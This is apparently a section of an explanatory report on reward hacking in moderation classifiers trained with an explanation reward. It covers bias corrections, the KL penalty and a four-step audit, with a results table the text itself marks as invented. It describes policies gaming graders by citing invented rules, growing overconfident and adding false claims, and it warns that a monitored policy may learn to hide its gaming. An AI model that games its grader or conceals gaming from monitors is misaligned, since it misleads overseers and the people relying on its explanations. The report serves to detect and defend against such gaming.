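If removing one bias exposes another, researchers can correct several together. When Fein and colleagues removed the directions for length, position and uncertainty at once, average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. They conclude that the correction did no significant damage, but their statistical test allowed for a loss of up to five points, which is about the gap between the best and fifth-best models on the leaderboard.

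Another approach is to use several graders, since fooling all of them may be harder. According to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), this reduces gaming but doesn't eliminate it. The survey also describes methods that score length and quality separately, to weaken the connection between them.

Lamparth and colleagues warn that even correcting for several biases protects only against those a developer has measured. A policy corrected for length, confidence and sycophancy could still learn to cite more rules. They also advise developers to state whether they correct biases together or in sequence, because the order can change the result when the corrections differ in kind.

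### Staying close to the starting model

A more general safeguard is to penalise a policy for moving too far from the model it started as. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(probability under the policy ÷ probability under the starting model) over the policy's outputs. Training then maximises

grader's score − β × KL divergence

In theory, the best policy under this objective multiplies the starting model's probability of each output by exp(reward ÷ β), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose 0.5% of a classifier's explanations cite an invented rule, and the grader gives them 0.5 more points than the others. With β = 0.5, the best policy writes such explanations 1.3% of the time. With β = 0.1 the share is 43%, and with β = 0.02 it is almost 100%. Real training stops before reaching the best policy, and GRPO rescales the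 rewards, so these figures only illustrate how strongly β affects the share.

The penalty also holds back good explanations. If honest explanations that connect a post to the right rule are as rare as those that game the grader and earn the same extra reward, the penalty limits them just as strongly.

Meta and VULPO's developers both set β to zero, which removes the penalty. Liu and colleagues say they did this because they found that their moderation models consistently performed better without it, which they attribute to freer exploration. Li and colleagues say they did it because they found that the penalty slowed training and made almost no difference to VULPO's performance. Neither team reports whether the penalty would have reduced gaming.

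The penalty doesn't reliably prevent gaming. Lamparth and colleagues' policy became overconfident despite being trained with β = 0.02. They also cite work showing that the penalty can fail when a few outputs receive extremely large undeserved rewards. That problem is less likely with a rubric score capped at 1, but a small β can still allow a common error to spread.

### An audit for a moderation classifier

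The following audit combines methods from these studies, but nobody has tested it as a whole. It compares a moderation classifier before and after training with an explanation reward, using 1,000 expert-labelled posts held out from training.

1. Measure label accuracy on the posts. Report precision and recall separately, because a combined score can hide a shift towards one label.
2. Choose posts that both versions label correctly and for which their explanations differ in length by no more than 10%. Show moderators each pair without saying which version wrote which, and ask which explanation is better. Record how many posts had no match, since a large number means that training has changed the length.
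3. Score both sets of explanations again with a model from a different family that had no role in training. Use the training rubric first, to look for the original grader's mistakes. Then have the model compare the explanations without a rubric, to look for qualities the rubric omits.
4. Check the evidence. Software can confirm that quoted words appear in the post and that cited rules exist. Moderators then check whether each rule applies and whether the other claims are true.

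In the last step, the developer should count false claims both per explanation and as a share of all claims. A change in the length of explanations can by itself change the number of false claims per explanation, as seems to have happened at Meta.

The invented results below show how the checks work together.

| Check | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, out of 1,000 | 880 | 884 |
| Training grader's average score | 0.62 | 0.84 |
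| Unrelated grader's average score, same rubric | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Moderators' choices in 200 matched pairs | 53% | 47% |
| Claims per explanation | 4 | 6 |
| False claims per explanation | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The labels have hardly changed. The training grader's score rose by 0.22, but the unrelated grader's rose by only 0.10, so much of the gain may come from the training grader's mistakes. The moderators' 47%, based on 200 pairs, has a 95% interval of about 40% to 54%, which gives no sign of improvement. The share of false claims has doubled from 5% to 10%.

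A developer with these results should look at the criteria on which the two graders disagree, then repeat the audit on earlier checkpoints to find when the false claims began to increase. The developer should keep the audit's scores out of the reward because, according to the survey of reward models, a policy trained under monitoring may learn to hide its gaming instead of stopping.

Even a classifier that passes all four checks may have chosen its labels for reasons it doesn't mention. To test for that, the developer would have to delete or change parts of the posts and see whether the labels change.
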